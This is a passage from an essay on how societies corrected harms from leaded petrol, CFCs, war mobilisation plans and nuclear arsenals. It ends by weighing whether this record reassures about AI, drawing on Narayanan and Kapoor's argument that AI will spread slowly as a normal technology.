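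Average blood lead then fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980 as sales of lead declined, which made it very hard to defend the claim that exhaust barely mattered. By 1986 the agency had cut the amount of lead permitted in petrol by more than 90%, and in 1996 the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles.

Countries that acted later could act faster, because others had already proved the harm and made cars that ran without lead. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that researchers in Shanghai established between 1988 and 1996 that leaded petrol was poisoning children there. The city began phasing it out in 1997, and China banned it in 2000. The proportion of Shanghai children with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from 57.8% in 1997 to 25.7% a year later and 5.8% in 2006.

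More than 100 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. *Potential Health Risks of Lead Exposure from Early Life through Later Life* recounts that governments agreed to phase it out at a summit in South Africa that year. UNEP led the campaign. Innospec, the last big manufacturer of the additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* calls on the UK government to end this use.

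### What the delay cost

McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, which cites the figure, adds that more than 170 million of these Americans had blood lead above a level of clinical concern as children. The IQ loss averaged about 2.6 points a person and was roughly twice that for people born in the late 1960s.

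McFarland's team used blood surveys from 1976 onwards, estimated earlier blood lead levels from petrol sales, and converted both into IQ loss using a relationship found in studies of children. The estimates are least certain for people born before the surveys, who include some of the worst affected. IQ falls fastest at low doses, so a safety limit designed to prevent convulsions did not prevent most of the damage to intelligence. One study of young children found a loss of 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and only 2.5 more between 10 and 30.

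Losing a few IQ points is hard to notice in one child, but lowering a whole population's average puts many more children in the range where they need special help. The people affected can't recover what they lost, but their grandchildren grew up with far less lead, so for society this was costly misdirection rather than catastrophe. The benefit of leaded petrol does little to offset the harm, because refiners could have raised the quality of petrol in other ways, including by adding alcohol, which General Motors' own researchers knew about in the 1920s.

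### Predicting the loss of ozone

CFCs began as a safety improvement. Early refrigerators used gases that could poison or burn people, while CFCs were non-toxic and non-flammable. By the 1970s manufacturers also used them in spray cans, foams and solvents. James Lovelock and colleagues reported in 1973 that nearly all the CFCs ever produced were still in the air. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* quotes their judgement that the gases presented "no conceivable hazard".

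Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would eventually go. In his Nobel lecture, Rowland listed the ways in which the lower atmosphere usually gets rid of a chemical: visible sunlight breaks it apart, it dissolves in rain, or it oxidises. None of these works on CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. In 1974 Molina and Rowland proposed that the chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation:

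Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can start again. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978, based on a prediction that nobody had yet confirmed in the stratosphere. The ban is a good example of the anticipation Wildavsky thought was seldom possible. But CFCs in spray cans were easy to replace because cheap substitutes existed, and other uses kept growing. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued production would eventually reduce ozone by only 5–7%, and public interest faded.

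In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about half. According to the 1995 Nobel Prize press release, international negotiations had no real urgency until then.

No one had predicted the ozone hole. Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, thought this unsurprising because the hole forms only when several conditions occur together. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in two compounds that don't react with each other in air. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, they react on the surface of ice particles and release chlorine gas, which the returning spring sunlight splits into atoms. The resulting ozone loss rises with the square of the amount of chlorine monoxide (ClO). People had increased chlorine about sixfold, so this process became about 36 times as strong. As CFCs grew steadily,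 each increase therefore did more damage than an equal increase a few years earlier.

Detection might have come earlier with better instruments. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, simulated what modern satellites would have measured from 1950 onward. In their model, ozone loss high above the tropics stood out from natural variation in 1957, mainly because of carbon tetrachloride, an older solvent. Loss over Antarctica was detectable by 1976. But total ozone overhead would not have looked unusual in the 1950s, so even a very attentive scientist then would probably have missed the loss.

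### The treaty and the world without it

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It required rich countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century and let its members tighten the limits as evidence came in. Members tightened them within a few years, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a common fund helped pay for their switch away from CFCs. Every country has since joined.

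Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a future without limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, in which production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, global ozone fell 67% between 1980 and 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing by 2058 because the air had become cold enough for the ice chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica. Skin-burning summer radiation more than doubled across the northern middle latitudes by 2060. *UV-B–induced forest sterility* cites a 550% increase in DNA-damaging radiation there by 2065 and suggests that conifer forests could have declined widely.

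The simulation shows what the treaty prevented if the alternative was no response at all, but people would surely have reacted at some point in those 80 years. A late response would still have allowed great harm, since the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. Richard Stolarski, one of the modellers, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

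The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. Leaks of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials may be one cause of the delay, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The Montreal Protocol largely exempts this use. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the full new assessment will come out at the end of 2026, so the dates may change again.

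The ozone hole's size varies with the weather, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The ozone missing from the 2025 hole peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, because strong polar winds kept the air over Antarctica cold and isolated for longer. NASA's Paul Newman, who also led the simulation, estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at 2000 levels.

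### How much was luck

Paul Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), he considered what would have happened if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He thought a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause or could make the necessary measurements. He concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky", because no one had considered how chlorine or bromine might affect the ozone layer before 1974.

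Bromine destroys ozone about 45 times as effectively as chlorine, according to Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010). Manufacturers had ordinary reasons to prefer chlorine, since bromine is rarer and more expensive, and swapping it for chlorine in a typical refrigerant makes the molecule heavier and raises its boiling point. The choice was therefore not pure chance, though the article treats it that way. But these reasons had nothing to do with ozone. Nobody had checked how the chemicals would affect it, and the cheaper one happened to be less destructive.

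The timing was also lucky. In *Is this true?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagines CFCs in heavy use from 1800, when chemists could not have explained the damage and did not know the ozone layer existed. Another replies that mass refrigeration needed a lot of economic growth and chemistry, and that the same growth produced scientists who could study the harm and a movement to stop it. That reply is reasonable for 1800 but weak for the 1950s, when industry could already make these compounds in bulk and nobody was looking for the damage.

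Crutzen's remark limits what the ozone case can prove. Scientists and governments responded well to a harm that built up over decades, but they could have failed against a faster one. The treaty is therefore better evidence that institutions can correct a slow global hazard than that they would have coped with any hazard industry produced.

### What the "Late lessons" reports can show

The European Environment Agency published two collections of such cases. The 2001 volume had 14, including asbestos, benzene and the ozone hole. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases including leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. The editors chose topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and an academy of occupational health specialists, and invited authors who had already worked extensively on each case. Most of the cases are what the agency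 calls false negatives, meaning that early warnings existed but nobody acted on them.

Lags of several decades are common, though the dates below need some judgement, as they did for fossil energy.

| Hazard | First credible warning | Effective correction | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, United Kingdom | 1898 | 1999 | 101 years |
| Leaded petrol for cars, United States | 1925 | 1986 | 61 years |
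| Leaded petrol for cars, worldwide | 1925 | 2021 | 96 years |
| DDT on crops, United States | 1962 | 1972 | 10 years |
| Antibiotics to speed animal growth, European Union | 1969 | 2006 | 37 years |
| CFCs, rich countries | 1974 | 1996 | 22 years |
| Fossil energy | 1965 or 1979 | None yet | 61 or 47 years so far |

Hindsight affects the second column. Henderson's warning seems credible partly because he turned out to be right, but in 1925 officials also heard confident experts who disagreed with him. The third column marks when most production or use ended, but the harm lasts longer. Ozone over Antarctica will need roughly 70 years after 1996 to recover.

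The sample is also biased, because the editors looked for hazards that people already recognised. It leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet, whose lags may be longer than any in the table. It also leaves out dangers that a company quietly fixed before anyone wrote a history, and including those would shorten the typical lag. Technologies that turned out to be harmless are mostly missing too. The reports can show how warnings fail, but not how often new technologies cause serious harm.

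The European Environment Agency tried to fill part of this gap with a study of false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in its second volume. They examined 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted against a danger that wasn't real. They found that only four were false alarms, including the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists were still debating it, or no regulation had followed the alarm.

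Hansen and Tickner's result is good evidence that critics of precaution overstate their list of false alarms, but it doesn't show that precaution does little harm. Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated a product and later evidence had cleared it. Their 88 cases would not include a useful drug that a company abandoned because approval looked too expensive, which is the kind of loss that worried Wildavsky most.

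### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem for anyone trying to steer a technology. People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this and recommended choosing technologies that people could still alter or abandon later, which is close to Wildavsky's wish to keep alternatives in use.

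CFCs fit the dilemma well. In 1930 a refrigerator company could easily have used something else, but nobody had any reason to ask it to. By 1985 ozone damage was an obvious reason to switch, but most of the world's refrigerators already contained CFCs.

Leaded petrol fits the dilemma less well, because Henderson and others foresaw the harm in 1925, when sales had barely begun and the manufacturer had suspended them. The obstacle was that officials asked critics to prove that motorists were being poisoned, when they could have asked the company to prove that they weren't. Citing the dilemma can therefore excuse a failure to act on available knowledge by making it look like unavoidable ignorance.

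The other half of the dilemma, that late change is expensive, may also be too pessimistic. Replacing leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals cost less than industry had claimed, because engineers found substitutes quickly once a deadline forced them to look.

### Conditions for success

Both corrections depended on the harm being measurable. Blood lead and the amount of ozone overhead are single numbers that change with the cause, so officials could check whether a rule was working. But someone independent had to do the measuring. Patterson came to the study of lead from geology, and the British Antarctic Survey had been recording ozone for decades before anyone had a practical use for the data.

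CFCs were easier to control because few companies made them. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, and a few dozen governments could regulate nearly all the rest. Leaded petrol also had very few producers, but this contributed to the delay, because one small group could pay for most of the research and present a united position. Having few producers seems to make regulation easier once governments are determined to act, but harder while the facts are still in dispute. Fossil fuels have thousands of producers and also a well-funded lobby.

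Substitutes changed the politics in both cases. DuPont opposed strict limits on CFCs for years, but in 1986 it accepted the case for international limits, which would also bind its competitors and create a market for the replacements it was developing. Carmakers turned against lead when they needed catalytic converters, which lead damages. The substitutes also caused harm. MTBE, which many refiners added to petrol in place of lead, contaminated groundwater and became a case in the agency's 2001 volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (as listed by Agriculture XPRT). Many of the gases that replaced CFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce them too. Total harm still fell greatly in both cases.

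Correction required institutions that could compel companies to act and keep monitoring them. The US Environmental Protection Agency could order refiners to act and defend its order in court. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was usually the better choice. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the Chinese authorities acted. That correction took only a couple of years because monitoring stations were already in place. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

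## War plans and nuclear arsenals

The harms in the civilian cases built up over years or decades, so people had time to notice them and argue about a response. Military technology can do its damage in weeks or minutes, so the civilian cases alone may understate the danger. The mobilisation plans of 1914 and the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War help to check whether they do.

### Railway timetables in July 1914

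Before the First World War, every large European power except Britain relied on conscripts who had gone home after their training. Each of these powers had to mobilise before it could fight, calling several million men back to their units. The National Archives' *Timetable mobilisation* describes how the men, guns, horses, fodder and ammunition all had to move by railway timetable. Ham writes in *War by train timetable* that France needed 10,000 trains.

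Germany had the most dangerous plan. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and the Schlieffen Plan sent most of its army west to defeat France before Russia was ready. Any Russian preparation used up time that Germany was counting on. Under the plan, even a war with Russia over the Balkans would begin with an invasion of France through neutral Belgium. Other armies could in principle mobilise and wait behind their own frontiers, but German troops had to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising.

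The English historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed these plans for most of the First World War. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), he argued that statesmen used mobilisation as a threat and expected it to work without a fight, but "the deterrent failed to deter". In his best-known sentence on the subject, quoted in Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, he called the war "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On his account, Austria-Hungary and Serbia would have quarrelled anyway, but the quarrel spread across Europe because governments had no way to threaten war without starting it.

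Taylor's best evidence comes from 1 August, when Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France neutral and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that this was impossible. In 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its plan for a main deployment against Russia, so the army was prepared only for a larger war than the Kaiser wanted. This is reverse adaptation, though Moltke may have been more of an obstacle than the railways. The general in charge of the railways later insisted that he could have turned much of the army around.

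Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that leaders understood what mobilisation meant and chose it. Russian ministers knew that general mobilisation would very probably bring war with Germany, and ordered it once they thought war unavoidable. The Tsar's behaviour supports this, because he kept control of the decision even though his generals were pushing hard. On 29 July he withdrew an order for general mobilisation he had already approved, and he reissued it the next day only after his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, pressed him.

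The moderator of Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014) points out that governments also had military plans during earlier Balkan crises, yet contained those crises without a general war. Something besides the timetables must have differed in 1914.

Trachtenberg later gave the time pressure more weight, in an essay published with replies from two critics. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, disagree about how far Germany was to blame, but the essay reconstructs the last week in detail. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on secret preparations that would let it mobilise faster. German intelligence noticed, and on the 28th Moltke warned that Germany's position was getting worse by the day. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had assumed that Russia was bluffing. He changed course when he learned on the 29th that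 Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. Britain had also begun to press for mediation. Russia's general mobilisation then ended the negotiations before they had properly begun.

So military schedules did cut diplomacy short. Trachtenberg accepts this but adds that the same military steps had started the diplomacy, because governments became interested in a settlement only once they believed war was near. Until then, none had thought much about possible terms. On his account, the plans explain why diplomats had days instead of weeks, but not why governments were willing to risk war over Serbia.

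Both critics blame the plans even less. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, which would make the order of the mobilisations almost irrelevant. Stephen Schuker thinks German leaders seized on an excuse to strike first, and argued in Time that few nations risk such a conflict unless their leaders believe the national interest requires it. Trachtenberg also noted that the timetable theory was appealing because it excused politicians everywhere. The theory also suited later reconciliation between France and Germany. RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011) reports that French and German historians agreed that school textbooks should not blame one country more than another.

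Weapons still matter in the accounts that stress choice. Bethmann later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", because the generals had told him that Germany could fight without being defeated in 1914 but not two years later, when Russia would be stronger. Some French generals also thought they would never get a better moment for war. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* lists this fear of missing the best moment among several causes, along with nationalism and the general staff's faith in attack. That faith was badly mistaken, and leaders who understood their own weapons better would have had less reason to hurry. Van Evera (1984) points out that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened the defender, while Europeans increasingly expected short wars that the attacker would win.

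The strongest remaining argument for blaming the plans is that they helped spread the war. Germany's plan took the fighting into Belgium within days, which gave Britain its public reason to join. But France was Russia's ally and its leaders intended to support Russia, so a more flexible German plan might not have kept the war in the east. The plans probably made a general war more likely and certainly made it come faster, but most of the responsibility lies with the people who used them.

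The result was a catastrophe in the strict sense, because nobody could have undone it within a lifetime. Around ten million soldiers died, along with millions of civilians. An essay in The New York Review of Books traces the rise of the Bolsheviks to the war and says the war made fascism possible.

### Matching targets to weapons

Historians have largely abandoned the timetable theory, but it may have done some good. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Barbara Tuchman's popular version mistaken but of considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy had read her book and was afraid of repeating 1914. The US nuclear war plan at the time was in some ways more rigid than Schlieffen's.

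Winner had such arsenals in mind when he described how a large technical system finds a threat to justify its growth. He thought this worked best when defence establishments on two continents could each point to the other, which he called "the perfect circle". The late 1950s fit his description well. American politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. Later warhead counts fit his description less well. The American stock peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and then shrank, while the Soviet stock kept growing to about 40,000 in 1986. If each side had simply copied the other, the Soviet Union would have stopped much earlier.

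Truthout's *Briefing the President, but Keeping the Public in the Dark* reports that in the late 1950s the United States had more than 7,000 warheads and was adding nearly 20 bombs a day. By 1961 it had more than 22,000, according to Fox News' *Declassified Cold War files reveal America's extensive nuclear target list*. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, studied what weapons it would need for a war in 1959. Its study covered 1,200 cities from East Germany to China and included a category of target called "population", according to Common Dreams' *Declassified Cold War Files Show Disturbing Nuclear Targeting of Population Centers* (2015). The study was not a final target list, but a longer list of targets supported a larger order for bombs.

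The Air Force and Navy had separate plans that often targeted the same places, and President Eisenhower wanted one plan to end the duplication. Planners finished the Single Integrated Operational Plan, known as SIOP-62, in December 1960, and it took effect the following April. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes a plan to hit armed forces, cities and industry across the Soviet Union, China and allied countries in one enormous nuclear attack. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), the text of Kennedy's briefing, gives the purpose as "optimum employment of the US atomic delivery forces", which starts from the weapons and leaves out what a war would be meant to achieve.

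The way planners calculated damage shows how so many weapons came to seem necessary. They set a required probability of destroying each target. If one weapon has probability p of arriving and destroying it, and the weapons succeed or fail independently, then n weapons destroy it with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one weapon has a 65% chance of destroying a target, two have about an 88% chance and three about 96%. A planner who must reach 95% therefore needs the third weapon, although it adds only 8 percentage points. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) reports that a review in June 1964 kept a 95% damage requirement for the most important nuclear targets.

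SIOP-62 would have assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, according to the National Security Archive. One bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki in 1945. The strict damage requirement made more weapons look necessary, and as the stockpile grew, such a requirement looked easier to meet. War planners worked to satisfy a number that was easy to calculate, as American road planners did with level of service.

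American officials estimated that the plan would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Daniel Ellsberg, then working at the Pentagon, compiled a separate estimate. His book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) puts the total at about 600 million deaths, including those from fallout in allied and neutral countries. Nobody then counted deaths from the famine that smoke from burning cities might cause by blocking sunlight.

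Many of the people in charge disliked the plan. Senior commanders called it a "hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy", and Eisenhower reportedly said it frightened "the devil out of me". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was appalled and wanted to reduce the overkill. But the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) recounts that the first revision under him was still massively destructive.

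This looks partly like drift, since separate decisions about bombers, damage requirements and production added up to something that two presidents found excessive. But it was also partly deliberate. Eisenhower had relied on the threat of massive retaliation because it was cheaper than matching Soviet armies in Europe, and some officials were betting on deterrence, believing that a plan this terrible would never have to be used.

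### Alarms that turned out to be false

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about half sure. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

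Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as is often claimed, but the evidence doesn't establish that he did. He had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from ground radar, which would have shown nothing. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and Soviet leaders at the time seriously feared a surprise attack.

In *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, Patricia Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. American warning centres raised false alarms in 1979, when a training simulation appeared on live screens as a large Soviet attack, and in 1980, when a faulty computer chip produced a similar warning. Lewis and colleagues concluded that individuals had saved the situation several times by using their own judgement, often against protocol.

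It is hard to say how close any of these incidents came. The yearly risk of war from a false alarm is roughly

(serious false alarms a year) × (chance that commanders believe one) × (chance that a leader then launches)

Historians can count some of the alarms, but they can only guess at the other two numbers because no leader has launched in response to an alarm. Several alarms were dismissed at the first check, which suggests that the safeguards worked. In others, the outcome seems to have depended on who happened to be on duty. The published list is incomplete because Russia and China have released far less than the United States. Researchers who look for alarming stories may also choose incidents that were still several steps from a launch.

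The incidents show that neither superpower had a warning system reliable enough for how fast it might have had to act. Any estimate of the danger from this period depends on whether each incident should count as a success or a warning.

The two governments made some corrections after these incidents. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow installed a direct communications link. After the 1979 false alarm, the United States moved its warning tests to a separate facility so that a simulation could not reach the live screens again. This was the trial and error Wildavsky described, but it was possible only because none of the errors had led to war.

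### Fewer warheads, fewer limits

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. This is one of the largest deliberate reversals of any technology, but it was slow. The Franck Report, written by scientists working on the American bomb, warned of an arms race in June 1945. The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, so correction took 42 years even if that treaty counts as effective correction.

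Treaties explain only part of the fall in nuclear arsenals. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, and then the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1991 he and President George H. W. Bush announced parallel withdrawals of thousands of short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty. An outside shock made possible cuts that years of argument had not achieved, much as the oil crisis had enabled change in France and the Netherlands.

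The danger has fallen much less than the number of warheads. If three weapons are aimed at one city, removing two barely changes what would happen to the people there. Russia and the United States still own nearly nine-tenths of all warheads and keep hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes.

The legal limits on these arsenals have also expired. New START, in force from 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding cap for the first time in decades. Both countries could load spare warheads onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new ones. China is expanding its much smaller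 arsenal, and some American officials cite this as a reason to deploy more American warheads, which adds a third country to the circle Winner described.

### When there is no time to correct

Correction came late in the civilian cases, but people could still reduce the remaining harm. In July 1914, governments had about a week between the first serious military preparations and the declarations of war, and in 1983 they would have had minutes. Better information would have helped in both cases, but when a harm arrives all at once, no institution can study it for twenty years and then regulate it.

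Defenders of nuclear weapons can argue that the weapons prevented a third world war, in which case even SIOP-62 did more good than harm. The absence of direct war between the great powers since 1945 is real evidence for this, though memories of the last war and satisfaction with existing borders may explain some of it. Deterrence also makes war less likely but much more destructive if it comes, so eighty years without one are weak evidence of how much harm deterrence will eventually do.

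Nuclear war could have done, and could still do, far more harm than any of the civilian cases, except perhaps extreme warming. In a 2022 study, Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. The figure depends on disputed assumptions about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Most researchers expect that some people would survive such a war, so it would be a catastrophe but probably not an existential one.

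Drift therefore seems to have contributed to one catastrophe, the outbreak of the First World War in 1914, though deliberate choices contributed more. The nuclear arsenals made a worse catastrophe possible for decades. It did not happen, partly because of deterrence and careful officers and partly because of luck, which nobody can measure.

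## How far the record reassures about AI

Most of the civilian technologies that nobody steered did costly but largely repairable harm, and some people expect the same of AI. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier technologies did their harm slowly enough for people to notice.
2. Once people noticed, they changed course before the harm ruined their society.
3. AI spreads through the same companies, laws and habits as those technologies did.
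4. So AI drift will probably be costly but correctable.

History only partly supports the claims about noticing and correcting harm. Leaded petrol did its damage slowly, but that is also why people overlooked it for so long. Fossil energy still has no effective correction, and diplomats in July 1914 had about a week to act. Even so, the pattern fits cars, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs well enough that how far the record reassures about AI depends largely on whether AI will spread as they did.

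### Why AI may spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, may transform the economy but is still a tool that people can and should control.

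Their argument depends on separating invention from diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Diffusion happens as people and organisations adopt products built with those methods. A laboratory can release a much better model overnight, but it has little effect outside until workers change their habits and firms change their procedures. On this view, even very fast progress in the laboratory would affect the economy over decades.

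Electricity is their main precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from switching to electricity alone. The large gains came after they had redesigned the whole building around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Each industry had to work out these changes by experiment.

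Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

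They also expect AI to be corrected much as earlier technologies were. Steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and garment factories once competed by cutting corners on safety, until regulators made them bear the cost of accidents. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind.

The record on social media is less reassuring. TikTok pushed its rivals towards feeds chosen by algorithms, and regulators have been slow to act because researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds do. Officials could track lead exposure with a single measure, the level in children's blood, but no such measure exists for the health of public debate. Much of the worry about AI drift concerns people's judgement, politics and culture, so social media may be a better guide to it than self-driving cars.

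Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can foresee most of AI's harms, so they recommend resilience, as Wildavsky did, but with a larger role for government. They want governments to fund research on risks, require companies to report failures, protect whistle-blowers, set up early-warning systems and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. If thousands of products relied on one model, one flaw could affect them all, much as a single fungus could attack nearly the whole American corn crop in 1970.

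They admit that some of these policies, such as releasing models openly, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Their programme therefore suits the future they expect but would be dangerous if someone built such an AI, which they consider unlikely. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. This is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it means their reassurance doesn't cover military technology, the kind that came closest to disaster in the past.

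### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor use the Industrial Revolution as an example of what a normal technology can do to a society. It crowded people into cities, where they worked in harsh conditions, and socialism arose partly in response. They expect AI's most important harms to be of this kind, large but not existential.

Britain's hand weavers fared worst. They did well at first, because cotton-spinning machines made their yarn cheaper, but then factories adopted the power loom. Knowable Magazine reports that hand weavers earned 240 old pence a week in 1806 and 99 in 1820, while factory wages stayed at around 120. David Ricardo, a leading economist of the time, had believed machines would necessarily benefit workers. He changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers, according to the Stone Center (2026), a research centre at MIT.

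Wages stagnated well beyond weaving. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) describes an early period in which output per worker rose but real wages did not. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century.

How much of this the machines caused is disputed. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, blames debt from the Napoleonic Wars and repeated bad harvests. It adds that labour productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, so there was not much gain to share. This is a good explanation of why average incomes rose so slowly, but a weaker one of why weavers' pay fell by almost 60% while factory wages held steady. The power loom can't explain all of that fall either. Britain had only about 14,000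 power looms in 1820, compared with roughly 240,000 hand weavers, so overcrowding in the trade and the slump after the war must have caused part of it.

The labour reforms came late. In 1784 Thomas Percival, a Manchester doctor investigating a fever at a nearby cotton mill, warned that children were working too long. Parliament passed the first factory law with paid inspectors in 1833, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Correction took 49 or 63 years, depending on which law counts as effective. Workers also struggled to be heard. In 1819 the authorities used deadly force to break up a meeting of an estimated 60,000 people who had gathered in Manchester to demand political reform.

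This precedent supports the reassuring argument for Britain as a whole, which became far richer and much safer to work in, but the weavers never recovered what they lost. A weaver who was twenty in 1806 would have been in his sixties before wages began to keep up with productivity, and by then his trade had nearly disappeared. If AI takes several decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments will have about as long to respond as they had with the power loom, when they needed nearly all of that time.

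The IMF article points out that computers and the internet raised productivity much faster than early steam power did, and concludes that societies have become better at exploiting new technology. That is good for growth, but it may also leave people less time to notice a harm from AI and respond.

### What slow change does not settle

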